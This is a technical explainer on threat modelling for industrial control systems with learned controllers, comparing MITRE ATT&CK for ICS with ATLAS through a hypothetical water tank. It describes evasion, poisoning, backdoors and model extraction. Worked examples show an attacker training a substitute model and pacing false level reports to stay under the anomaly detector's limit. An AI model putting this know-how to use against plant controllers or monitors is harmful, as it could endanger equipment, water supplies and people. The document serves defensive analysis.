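# Threat Modelling for Industrial Control Systems That Use Machine Learning

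## How an AI-enabled industrial controller works and what a threat model describes

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process, such as a waterworks, a refinery or an assembly line. Engineers also call it operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology. The main worry in an office is usually the data, but a wrong instruction in a plant can open a valve, burn out a motor or injure someone, so safety comes first, followed closely by keeping the process running.

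Some of these systems are now AI-enabled controllers, which means they include a machine-learning model. The model is fitted to past data and may estimate the state of the process, detect anomalies, recommend actions to an operator or issue commands itself. An intruder can attack the controller through its network and devices, as with any control system, or through the data that its model reads and learns from. Security specialists catalogue these two kinds of attack separately, mainly in ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS respectively, two public knowledge bases that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. However, both kinds often pass through the same sensors, databases and workstations.

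A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, how they could reach it and what the consequences would be. To write one for an AI-enabled controller, an analyst must first know where the controller's inputs come from and where its outputs go.

### One control cycle at a water tank

The basic unit of a control system is the control loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and works out an instruction for an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, which carries it out. The sensor then measures how the process responds. Control loops run continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Measurements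 and status reports from the process are called telemetry. A message that tells a controller or actuator to change what it does is called a command.

A hypothetical water tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, so each centimetre of depth holds 100 litres, and it overflows at 4.0 m. A sensor reports the water level, and meters report the inflow and outflow. A pump can raise the level by up to 5 cm a minute. A learned controller, meaning a model trained on the tank's past records, sets the pump to fill the tank until the reported level reaches 3.0 m.

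Suppose the sensor reports 2.90 m. The model takes that level and the latest flows as input and returns a pump setting. The pump runs, and a minute later the sensor reports 2.93 m. The cycle repeats until the sensor reports 3.00 m and the controller stops the pump. The model uses the reported level, whatever the true level is, so if the report is wrong, even a sound model will give the wrong pump setting.

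The tank has two safeguards. One is a detector that checks the level reports against the flow meters. Each minute it calculates a residual, the difference between the reported change in level and the change that the flows predict:

residual = reported change in level − (volume in − volume out) ÷ 10 m²

If 400 litres enter and 100 litres leave, the level should rise by 3 cm. A reported rise of 2.6 cm gives a residual of −0.4 cm, which ordinary meter noise could explain. A report of no change gives a residual of −3 cm, and the detector raises an alarm because the magnitude exceeds the 2 cm limit. That limit corresponds to 200 litres of unexplained water in a minute.

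The other safeguard is a hard-wired float switch at 3.8 m. Rising water lifts the float, which breaks the pump's electrical circuit without using the network or any software. At the pump's full rate, the water takes 16 minutes to rise from 3.0 m to the switch and would take another four to overflow.

Larger plants use safety instrumented systems for the same purpose. These consist of sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Historically they were physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, but NIST notes that some modern designs exchange data with it. Unlike the float switch, the detector is not separate, because it receives its inputs over the same network that carries the controller's inputs.

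### The slower cycle from historian to model

Engineers produce the controller's model in a second cycle, which may take months, whereas the control loop takes a minute. A database called the historian stores the plant's past telemetry. Engineers select some of those records, clean them, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until its errors on the records are small. They test the model, preferably on records that the algorithm has not used, and load it into the controller. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the building of a model the training stage and its use the deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2).

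Models are usually retrained after deployment. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes an AI system in which data from daily operation go back to the training environment for continuous or periodic retraining. Plants have good reason to retrain, because a model fits the data less well as pumps wear, sensors drift and managers change the process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* includes this "model drift" among the main risks of using AI in a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued that guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

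Attackers can also exploit retraining. Vassilev and colleagues observe that plants often retrain their attack detectors on data collected during operation to keep up with drift, and that an attacker who can influence those data can influence the retrained detector.

Historian data contain few records of dangerous conditions, and CISA mentions the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases. At the tank, a controller that works well leaves almost no records above 3.0 m, so the training data hold little information about what to do at 3.5 m. A pressure or flow reading matters to the operator for a moment, but a model trained on it may retain it in statistical form for much longer. CISA also warns that a central store of operating data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the process.

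The two cycles affect each other. The controller uses telemetry to choose the next command, the command changes the process, and the historian records the change as data for later retraining of the model. A single false reading can therefore cause harm immediately through the controller and again months later through retraining.

### Where the equipment and the AI sit

In a real plant, several layers of equipment stand between the sensor and the historian. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators according to a stored program. Supervisory systems oversee many controllers. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems do this for scattered assets such as pipelines, and might poll the field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and send them new set points. Within one site, the supervisor is often a distributed control system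 (DCS). Operators follow the process and change settings on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI), while engineers program the PLCs from an engineering workstation. In the general SCADA layout that NIST gives, the HMI shares a local network with the workstation, which can rewrite a controller's program, and the historian, whose data can train the controller's model.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. Plants use the levels to divide their networks, ideally with firewalls that pass traffic only between neighbouring levels. CISA uses them to show which kinds of AI are found at each level.

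| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI, according to CISA | At the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones | Level sensor, flow meters, pump, float switch |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | PLC with the learned controller |
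| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, HMI | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Detector, operator's screen |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators | Historian |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Workflow optimisation with agents and language models; joint analysis of OT and IT data | Company offices |

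Predictive models, which output a number or a category, are the main type at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt, belong mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA writes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible falsehoods, which is a reason for caution about moving them to lower levels. CISA's guidance mixes established and potential uses and gives no counts, so an analyst cannot tell from it how common any of them is.

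Most of the uses in the table are advisory. A model that predicts when a bearing will fail sends its output to a maintenance planner, who can ignore it. CISA urges more care with "active" systems, which directly influence control, because a problem in one can escalate before operators notice. The tank's controller is an active system, which makes it a harder case than most.

The levels are also less separate in practice than in the model. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and according to CISA they may need an internet connection to function. A level 1 device can then depend on a vendor's computers outside the plant, and an analyst who looked only at neighbouring levels would miss that connection.

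### The parts of a threat model

An analyst can write a threat model as a list of entries, each naming an asset, an attacker, the attacker's access, a route and a consequence.

The asset is whatever needs protection. At the tank, it might be the water supply, the pump or the accuracy of the level reports. Using a learned model adds the training records and the model's parameters to the list. The sources of threats to OT that NIST names include hostile governments, terrorist groups, malicious intruders and disgruntled employees. Attackers differ a good deal in skill, patience and knowledge of the plant, and an employee may know exactly how fast the tank fills.

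Access means what the attacker can already reach or change. Vassilev and colleagues describe access to an AI system as a set of capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the deployed model, or may only be able to query the model and read its answers. They treat the attacker's knowledge separately. A white-box attacker knows the model and its training data in full, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's responses, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge.

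The route is the path from that access to the asset, component by component. The consequence is what happens at the end of the route, which in a plant should be a physical or operational event. NIST's guide gives useful examples: operators can no longer see or control the process, someone changes a command or an alarm threshold without authority, false information leads operators to take the wrong action, or a safety system fails when people need it.

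Two entries in a threat model can end in the same tank overflow but differ in the attacker's access, the delay and the places where a defender might notice something. In one, the attacker has access to the network between the level sensor and the controller, and sends a false level report. In the other, the attacker can write only to the historian, and alters records there so that the model, once retrained on them, fills the tank too high. Both entries must also explain why the float switch failed, because it ought to stop the pump at 3.8 m. If the switch works, the worst result is a tank 80 cm fuller than intended.

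Plant engineers and machine-learning specialists can misunderstand each other over the word "availability" when they fill in such entries together. To the engineer, it means that the process keeps running. Vassilev and colleagues use "availability breakdown" for an attack that stops people from getting timely and reliable service from a model, and "integrity violation" for one that makes the model produce the outputs an attacker wants. An integrity violation in the model can easily cause a loss of availability in the plant, for instance when an attacker makes the model raise false alarms and the operators shut the pump down in response. It helps to specify each time whether the model or the process is affected.

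### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

Three kinds of attack on the model itself recur in the literature, and the definitions here follow Vassilev and colleagues.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a deployed model's input so that its output is wrong, usually keeping the altered input close to a genuine one. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to see. In security applications, altered inputs also have to respect the constraints of the data. At the tank, for example, the alarm goes off if the reported level departs from the level implied by the metered flows by more than 2 cm in a minute.

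An attacker can poison a model during training by inserting or modifying training samples (data poisoning) or by changing the model or its parameters directly, for example through a supplier (model poisoning). The attacker may aim to degrade the model in general or to change its output in a few chosen cases. Attackers can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model produce their chosen output whenever a particular pattern appears in the input.

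Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. They cite incidents including the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In each case the model kept learning from new data after its release, as a model does in a plant that retrains from its historian. But outsiders cannot write to a historian as easily as they could to a public chatbot, so these cases show that the method works but not that it is likely in a plant.

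In model extraction, an attacker tries to learn a model's architecture or parameters, typically by submitting many queries and studying the outputs. An exact copy is out of reach, and even a functionally equivalent one can be computationally prohibitive, but attackers often need neither. They can train a substitute model, use their full knowledge of it to design an evasion attack, and then try the same altered inputs on the original, since such attacks frequently transfer between models. Extraction is therefore more often preparation for another attack than a goal in itself, because it moves a black-box attacker towards white-box knowledge.

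The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks on the model and leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This division keeps their work manageable, but an intruder in a plant has no reason to stick to one kind of attack. Someone who copies the model file from an engineering workstation gets everything an extraction attack could reveal, and more, without querying the model.

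### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

"AI attack" can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses AI. NIST separates the two in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. The draft has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The first two overlap in a plant that uses a learned anomaly detector, because the detector is both a defence and a model that needs securing.

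Attacking AI is different from using AI to attack. An intruder who edits the tank's training records by hand is attacking AI without using any. AI can also be used against a controller that may contain no AI, as when an intruder sets an AI agent to look for weaknesses in an old PLC. Evasion, poisoning and extraction are attacks on AI, although an attacker may well use AI to carry them out. That assistance belongs in the threat model's description of the attacker, because it can increase the attacker's skill and speed. The description of the level report, the historian and the float switch stays the same.

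## What ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS each record

MITRE's catalogues name the steps in an attacker's route and describe them in a common format. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as keeping access to a network after a restart. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. Each entry has a number and a description, and many have examples from real incidents and suggested defences.

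ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS both take their format from ATT&CK for Enterprise, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary company computers and networks. But MITRE built the two from different evidence, which explains much of what each one lacks.

### From the Ukrainian grid to ATT&CK for ICS

In December 2015 a hacking group known as Sandworm took control of operators' workstations at Ukrainian electricity companies and sent commands to the circuit breakers in their substations. Attackers hit the grid again in December 2016, this time with Industroyer, malware that can command substation equipment by itself. Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020) write in *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems* that the two attacks increased demand for a version of ATT&CK that covered control systems.

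MITRE's researchers first tried to describe industrial attacks with the existing Enterprise entries. These covered the early stages, when intruders were still crossing office systems to reach the plant. For example, Enterprise had entries for the way Industroyer scanned the network to find relevant computers, but none for its last step, changing the state of switches and breakers. MITRE created ATT&CK for ICS to fill this gap. It concentrates on Purdue levels 0 to 2, because attackers usually need control of those levels to affect the process, and leaves the office part of the route to Enterprise. A full account of an intrusion into a plant could therefore require both catalogues, even if the plant used no machine learning.

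The list of tactics in ATT&CK for ICS went through three major versions. The first included Disruption and Destruction, and the second replaced them with Compromise Integrity and Physical Impact. The March 2020 version had 11 tactics, including two specific to industry. By then, MITRE had given 103 people from 36 organisations access to the draft for review.

### The evidence behind a technique

People often describe ATT&CK as a record of what attackers have actually done. That is nearly right for the ICS catalogue, which rests largely on public reports of real incidents, but its rules are a little looser. Alexander and colleagues distinguish four categories of evidence:

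- Reported: public sources describe attackers using the technique.
- Reported, non-public: the technique is public knowledge, but the reports of its use are confidential.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to publish.
- Unreported: no source, public or private, describes any use by attackers.

The last category includes published research on offensive methods, such as PLC-Blaster, which had "not yet been seen in the wild" but which MITRE thought attackers could reasonably adopt. In such cases, MITRE judges how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to use it.

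To be included in ATT&CK for ICS, a technique must also affect the control system. The Shamoon malware infected business systems at oil and gas plants but did not affect the control systems, so it belongs in ATT&CK for Enterprise. Ransomware that starts in an office can still qualify for the ICS catalogue if it disrupts the plant.

Relying on incident reports is the weak point because, according to Alexander and colleagues, published reports on ICS attacks are limited and victims never make most incidents public. The catalogue will also be slow to cover new kinds of equipment, since somebody has to attack the equipment, and somebody else has to investigate and report the attack, before MITRE has much to record.

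### Version 20 and the two industrial tactics

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques and 18 assets in the ICS catalogue. The catalogue draws on 10 campaigns (sets of related intrusions), whereas Enterprise has 227 techniques and draws on 57 campaigns. The release added campaigns against US water utilities. It also added techniques for attacking AI and for using AI in attacks, but MITRE put these in Enterprise. The new ICS techniques concern running malicious code and communicating with compromised devices. The lack of ICS techniques aimed at learned controllers is only weak evidence that nobody attacks them, because few plants may have such controllers, or investigators may not have examined the models.

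Assets are classes of equipment, such as human-machine interfaces or PLCs, which MITRE defines by function rather than by manufacturer or operating system. MITRE links a technique to an asset if an attacker has used it against that class of equipment, or if the asset shares a function or platform with another asset already linked to the technique. An engineer can therefore look up the techniques that apply to each item on a list of the plant's equipment.

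Most of the 12 tactics resemble those in Enterprise, though they can mean something different in a plant. Collection, for example, means learning enough about the process to disturb it, rather than stealing data as it usually does in an office.

The tactics specific to industrial systems are Impair Process Control and Inhibit Response Function. An attacker impairs process control by disrupting how the plant regulates its process, for instance by changing a controller's program. An attacker inhibits a response function by stopping safeguards or operators from correcting a failure, a hazard or an unsafe state, for instance by suppressing an alarm or shutting down a device. At the tank, making the pump run too long would impair process control, and silencing the detector would inhibit a response. Some techniques serve both aims. In 2020 MITRE listed Modify Control Logic under both tactics because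 safety systems run programs just as ordinary controllers do.

The separation makes sense because the two kinds of failure look different to operators. As Alexander and colleagues point out, a fault in ordinary process control usually shows promptly, but a safety system is dormant most of the time, so its faults can stay hidden until someone needs it. An attacker could silence the tank's detector weeks before touching the pump, and to the operators the detector would seem to be working normally. In June 2026, under version 19, MITRE listed 14 techniques for inhibiting responses and five for impairing control. Those figures show the variety of methods but not how often attackers use them.

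### False commands and false reports under one number

Before version 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE catalogued false commands and false measurements as separate techniques, Unauthorized Command Message and Spoof Reporting Message. Version 19 introduced sub-techniques to the ICS catalogue, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April show that the two became sub-techniques of a new technique, Unauthorized Message (T1692), as Command Message (T1692.001) and Reporting Message (T1692.002). MITRE regrouped the techniques for blocking commands and reports in the same way.

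MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) defines reporting messages as those that carry telemetry. An attacker might send either kind of message to disturb the process. False reports can also hide a problem or set off alarms that draw staff to the wrong place.

Joining them reflects the fact that some attacks use both. In the Maroochy water breach in Australia, the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and false instructions to pumping stations and the central computer. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) includes this case on its page for command messages, along with the 2015 attack in Ukraine and a 2026 campaign in which a group called CyberAv3ngers sent unauthorised commands to several victims' controllers. An analyst who looked only at the old entry for false reports could easily have missed Maroochy.

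Whether a message is unauthorised depends mainly on its sender. MITRE recommends that devices authenticate messages, and that defenders watch for well-formed messages whose source is not on the approved list for that destination. These measures work against an intruder who impersonates a sensor, but they do little if an approved sensor is wrong, or if an approved controller sends a bad command because someone has manipulated its inputs.

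### ATLAS and its two AI tactics

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published in October 2020. They used the layout of ATT&CK to catalogue attacks on machine learning. An early set of release notes, MITRE's *July 2022* (2022), gives 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK for Enterprise.

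The July 2026 data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) still has 16 tactics but now has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Much of the growth came after September 2025, when there were 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of large language models and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions with little human oversight. They thank 16 companies for contributions, including five banks and Siemens, which makes industrial controllers.

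The two tactics that MITRE did not take from Enterprise are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, including complete knowledge of its internals, queries through a public interface, indirect use through a product that contains the model, and access to the physical place where the model's data originate. Physical access is important for a plant because someone who can reach the tank's level sensor can influence the controller without touching a computer.

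AI Attack Staging covers preparation, in which an attacker may train a substitute for the target model, poison the target, or design and test false inputs. MITRE warns that some of this work is hard to prevent because the attacker can do it offline. For example, an attacker who has already copied the tank's historian records can train a substitute on a computer elsewhere, and the operators will see no sign of it.

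### Maturity ratings, platform labels and links

Since September 2025 MITRE has rated the maturity of each ATLAS technique, meaning the level of evidence behind its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked against realistic systems, for instance in a security exercise, and "realized" if attackers have used it in real incidents. The July 2026 file has 18 feasible entries, 92 demonstrated and 68 realized, counting techniques and sub-techniques together. More than 60% of the entries therefore describe attacks that researchers or testers have carried out but that MITRE has not recorded in real incidents. ATT&CK for ICS also draws on some research, but it has relied much more on incidents.

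Each rating applies to a technique in any setting, so the "realized" rating for Evade AI Model does not mean that anyone has evaded a model in a waterworks. In that entry, MITRE mentions only getting past malware detectors, network scanning and biometric checks. A technique can also have a higher rating than most of its sub-techniques. Craft Adversarial Data, which means designing false inputs, is "realized", but only one of its five sub-techniques, Manual Modification, has that rating. The other four, including the mathematical optimisation of inputs against a fully known model, are "demonstrated". In real incidents, attackers seem to have needed only some knowledge of the model and trial and error.

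MITRE also labels each entry with the platforms it applies to. The four labels are Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise, which covers steps that involve ordinary IT. No label is for industrial systems, and no technique in the July 2026 file is specific to them. The description of Initial Access comes fairly close, since it mentions edge devices such as sensor platforms as possible targets.

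The labels also roughly show how much of ATLAS is useful in a plant. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 70 carry the Predictive AI label, which fits the models typical of Purdue levels 0 to 3. Another 59 apply only to generative or agentic systems, which would matter mainly in the company's offices or where an AI agent has access to plant data. The remaining 49 carry only the Enterprise label.

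In ATLAS, 14 tactics and 37 techniques and sub-techniques, including Phishing and Valid Accounts, link to counterparts in ATT&CK. All of these links lead to ATT&CK for Enterprise. An analyst who follows them can learn how an intruder might steal an engineer's password, but won't reach ICS techniques such as Unauthorized Message.

### A false level reading in both catalogues

A falsified level reading at the tank is a good test because it is both a false message and a false input to a model. Suppose an attacker can alter messages between the level sensor and the learned controller. The water stands at 1.0 m and rises by 3 cm a minute, but the attacker reports a rise of only 2 cm. The residual of −1 cm is within the 2 cm limit, so the detector raises no alarm. If the controller relies on the reported level, it will keep the pump running until that level reaches 3.0 m, 100 minutes later. The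 true level would by then be 4.0 m, with the tank about to overflow, but the float switch cuts the pump off at 3.8 m, about seven minutes earlier.

But the controller also reads the flow meters, so the attacker cannot be sure how it will respond to a level reading that is inconsistent with theirs. A careful attacker would first copy some historian records, train a substitute for the controller on them, and test the attack on the substitute. The table matches each step to its closest entries.

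| Step at the tank | ATT&CK for ICS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Copy past records from the historian | A technique under Collection | AI Artifact Collection |
| Train a substitute controller and rehearse | None | Create Proxy AI Model; Verify Attack |
| Intercept the sensor's messages | Adversary-in-the-Middle | Physical Environment Access, loosely |
| Report a level that is too low | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | Craft Adversarial Data |
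| Keep the detector silent | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | None, as the detector is a fixed formula |
| Make the controller run the pump too long | Manipulation of Control, for the effect only | Evade AI Model, loosely |
| Overfill the tank | Damage to Property, if anything breaks | External Harms, in general terms |
| Retrain the controller on the false records | None | Training Data Poisoning |

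ATT&CK for ICS covers the interception, the false report and the physical result well. Its Impact techniques separate a temporary inability to see or control the process, which MITRE calls denial, from a lasting one, which it calls loss. But it does not record how the controller reasons, so its entries would be identical if the controller followed a fixed rule to stop at 3.0 m. This omission matters less in this case, because the false reading would fool the fixed rule too. However, an engineer can work out a fixed rule's response by reading the rule, while a learned controller's response to inputs unlike its training data may be hard to predict. ATT&CK for ICS has no entry for an attacker who looks for such inputs.

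The pump command is hard to classify in ATT&CK for ICS. It comes from the approved controller, in the correct format and at a normal time, so it is not an unauthorised message, and a defender searching the network for forged commands would find none. Manipulation of Control describes the outcome but not how a genuine controller came to cause it.

ATLAS has the opposite strengths. It covers the rehearsal in some detail, and its definition of adversarial data, inputs modified to produce the attacker's desired effect in a model, fits the false level exactly. The other entries fit less well. Evade AI Model concerns data that a model fails to identify correctly, which suits a malware detector, but the tank's controller chooses a pump setting and doesn't identify anything. Erode AI Model Integrity covers degrading a model until its owners lose confidence in it, but this attacker wants the operators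 to stay confident. Physical Environment Access would fit well if someone had tampered with the sensor itself, but it is a poor fit for messages altered on a network.

ATLAS barely covers the physical results of an attack. MITRE divides External Harms into financial, reputational, societal and user harm, and the theft of intellectual property. None of these naturally fits a burnt-out pump or a flooded building, so an analyst would have to use the general External Harms entry and add the engineering details.

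Neither catalogue has a separate entry for the harm that retraining on the stored false levels could cause if the attacker did not intend it. MITRE names eight kinds of equipment as targets of Unauthorized Message, including PLCs, human-machine interfaces and safety controllers, but not the historian. In ATLAS, Training Data Poisoning covers tampering with data collection, including effects that can outlast the false data, but MITRE defines it as something attackers do to influence the resulting model. If the attacker wanted only to overfill the tank that afternoon and never thought about retraining, a controller retrained on the records could still learn from the false levels.

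## Ways to combine the two catalogues

An analyst who matches each step of an attack to both catalogues gets two columns of names. The columns do not show whether two names describe the same act, or which steps make others possible. Four common ways to deal with this are to use the catalogues side by side, draw up a cross-reference table, merge the catalogues into one matrix, or attach techniques from both to a shared model of the plant's components and data flows. The shared model takes the most work, but only it represents how one step leads to the next.

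### Two lists side by side

To use the catalogues side by side, the analyst lists the techniques in ATT&CK for ICS that could work at the plant, then does the same with ATLAS. MITRE updates both catalogues, so the plant has almost nothing to maintain. The method is good at catching whole categories of attack that a team would otherwise forget, such as training a substitute for the controller, which plant engineers may never have considered, or silencing an alarm, which may not have occurred to data scientists. But the findings stay in two sets, often with two teams, so it is easy to overlook an attack that starts with a technique in one set and finishes with a technique in the other.

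CISA suggests a version of this method in its December 2025 guidance, with a different pair of catalogues. It advises security teams that use ATT&CK for Enterprise to add AI techniques from ATLAS. CISA offers this as an example and does not advise against using the ICS catalogue, and the pairing matches MITRE's own links, which run from ATLAS to Enterprise. Still, it is an odd example for guidance on operational technology, because Enterprise lacks the two industrial tactics, impairing process control and inhibiting response functions. A team at the tank that followed the example literally would have entries for stealing an engineer's password and for rehearsing on a substitute model. For the false level report it would have, at best, a general entry about manipulated data, and it would have no entries specific to a controller's program or a safety system.

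CISA also observes in the guidance that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, so the problem extends beyond this example. A plant with a learned controller needs all three lists: Enterprise for the attacker's route through the office network, ICS for the plant, and ATLAS for the model.

### Cross-reference tables and a test for sameness

A cross-reference table puts each entry of one list beside its nearest equivalent in another. The blanks, which mark entries with no equivalent, are often the most useful part. Kiribuchi and colleagues made such a table in 2025 to compare their list of attacks on AI with ATLAS. They found five kinds of attack missing from ATLAS, including adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a finished model for a harmful purpose, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory.

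The filled rows need more care, because entries with similar names can describe different acts. A reasonable test is to treat two entries as the same act only if they match on four points: the component the attacker touches, the access the attacker needs, the change the attacker makes and the immediate effect. The table applies this test to three pairs at the tank. Where the two entries in a pair differ, the cell lists the ICS entry first.

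| Entries (ICS / ATLAS) | Component | Access | Change | Immediate effect | Same act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Collection technique / AI Artifact Collection | Historian | Permission to read records | None | Attacker has a copy of the records | Yes |
| Reporting Message / Craft Adversarial Data | Link from sensor to controller / attacker's own computer | Place on the network / some knowledge of the model | Reported level / trial inputs | Controller reads a false level / attacker knows which level to send | No |
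| Supply Chain Compromise / AI Supply Chain Compromise | PLC's software / model or training data | Influence over a supplier | Program / parameters or records | PLC runs altered code / model gives wrong outputs | Usually no |

The test deliberately excludes the attacker's purpose. Someone might copy the historian's records to learn how the tank works or to train a substitute controller, but a defender would see the same copying either way and needs to count it only once. The supply-chain pair is a borderline case. If a vendor sells a PLC with a built-in model, an attacker at the vendor could alter the program and the model in one update, and the two entries would then describe the same act.

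All four points are necessary because process data usually show an attack's effects rather than the attacker's action, a limit noted in *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry* (2026), which proposes a way to match plant data to ATT&CK for ICS. The tank could overfill because of a false message, a misled model or a worn sensor. An analyst who matched entries by effect alone would put all three causes in one row, although each needs a different repair.

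Cross-reference tables also go out of date quickly. MITRE releases a new major version of ATT&CK twice a year, and its Center for Threat-Informed Defense revises its own mappings accordingly. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so anyone maintaining a table between the two may have to check 14 releases a year. Some releases change a catalogue's structure as well as its entries. In the April 2026 ATT&CK release, for example, MITRE split Enterprise's Defense Evasion tactic and published guidance on moving to the new tactics. The same release turned false commands and false reports into sub-techniques of one ICS technique, so any row that used the old entries needed rewriting.

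Even a perfectly maintained table shows only which entries are similar. It would not connect copying records with sending a false level, because the two have little in common, yet an attacker may learn from the copied records which level to send.

### One merged matrix

A published table that matches ATT&CK for ICS to ATLAS entry by entry is hard to find. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close with a short merged matrix. The survey covers robots, power grids and other physical systems that would run over future mobile networks. Its matrix combines five techniques from ATT&CK Enterprise, two from ATT&CK for ICS and one from ATLAS, because a single incident typically involves an ordinary intrusion, a step that blinds a machine-learning detector and a physical result, and "no individual matrix covers this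 full chain". The matrix also lists, for each technique, the data that might reveal it and a possible response.

The matrix lets a defender look up all eight techniques in one place. But the chain that Hussain and colleagues give as their reason for merging appears only in their text. The matrix has no column for what each technique makes possible, so a reader could not reconstruct the chain from its rows.

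It also shows how errors enter a merged list. Hussain and colleagues classify falsified sensor values as Modify Parameter, an ICS technique for altering a controller's settings, though Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message fits better. They call the ATLAS entry "Physical Adversarial Perturbation", but the number they give is for Craft Adversarial Data, which is broader. They also identify ICS techniques by numbers beginning with T0, a rule that stopped working in April 2026 when Unauthorized Message became T1692. These errors can affect how their system responds to an attack, because they intend it to choose its response by technique number.

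*Guarding the Grid* (Garcia Gonzalez and Bergeron, 2024) describes a much larger merger that did not include ATLAS. In the Defending OT with ATT&CK project, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense combined ATT&CK for ICS with ATT&CK for Enterprise and related lists for cloud services and containers. The combined list has 251 techniques and 441 sub-techniques for 20 kinds of equipment, arranged by Purdue level. Nine of the 20, including historians, engineering workstations, human-machine interfaces and firewalls, are hybrid assets, to which techniques from more than one list apply.

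The project started from equipment, so its method is easier to adapt than a finished matrix. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Model Methodology* has five steps. The team lists the equipment and software that an attacker could use to affect operations, gathers techniques from the relevant catalogues, and sets criteria for which to keep. It then reviews the techniques for each asset with specialists and records its reasons. Finally, it exports the collection in a format that other organisations' software can read.

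The team would have to include a learned model at the beginning, when it lists assets. The Center's examples of assets include PLCs, safety controllers and application servers, but no model or training pipeline, though parts of the pipeline would run on equipment that the Center lists. At the tank, the historian holds the training records, and engineers might train the model on their workstation. If the team listed only this equipment, the analyst would treat the historian as an ordinary database and the model as an ordinary file. To avoid this, the team could list the training records, the training program, the stored model and the running model as separate assets.

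The team would add ATLAS when it gathers techniques. The criteria could then exclude the 59 ATLAS entries that apply only to generative or agentic systems, unless the plant uses such systems. The review would need someone who understands how the model learns. These changes would fill the gaps in the collection, but the team would still have a separate list for each asset and no record of how an attacker gets from one asset to another.

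### Joins on a shared model

A shared model is a diagram of the plant's components and the data that pass between them. The analyst attaches each technique from either catalogue to the component or data flow where it would take place, and notes what the attacker must already have and what they would gain. MITRE describes techniques mostly in prose, so the analyst has to work out these requirements and gains for the particular plant.

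Two techniques join when the result of one supplies something that the other requires. In symbols, technique A joins to technique B if

results(A) ∩ requirements(B) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one item is in both sets. A route is complete when every requirement of every step comes from the attacker's starting position, the design of the plant or an earlier step.

Suppose the water in the tank stands at 3.00 m, the pump is off and nobody is drawing water. The controller learned from records with almost no levels above 3.0 m, so its response to a reported level of 3.40 m is hard to predict. An attacker trains a substitute model on copied records and finds that the substitute turns the pump back on at 3.40 m. To exploit this, the attacker must control the level that the real controller reads, which a false reporting message makes possible. If the reported level rises by 1 cm a minute, the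 residual stays within the detector's 2 cm limit, and the reported level reaches 3.40 m after 40 minutes.

| Technique | Catalogue | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Artifact Collection | ATLAS | Permission to read the historian | Past levels, flows and pump settings |
| Create Proxy AI Model | ATLAS | Those records | A substitute controller |
| Craft Adversarial Data | ATLAS | The substitute | A level that restarts the pump |
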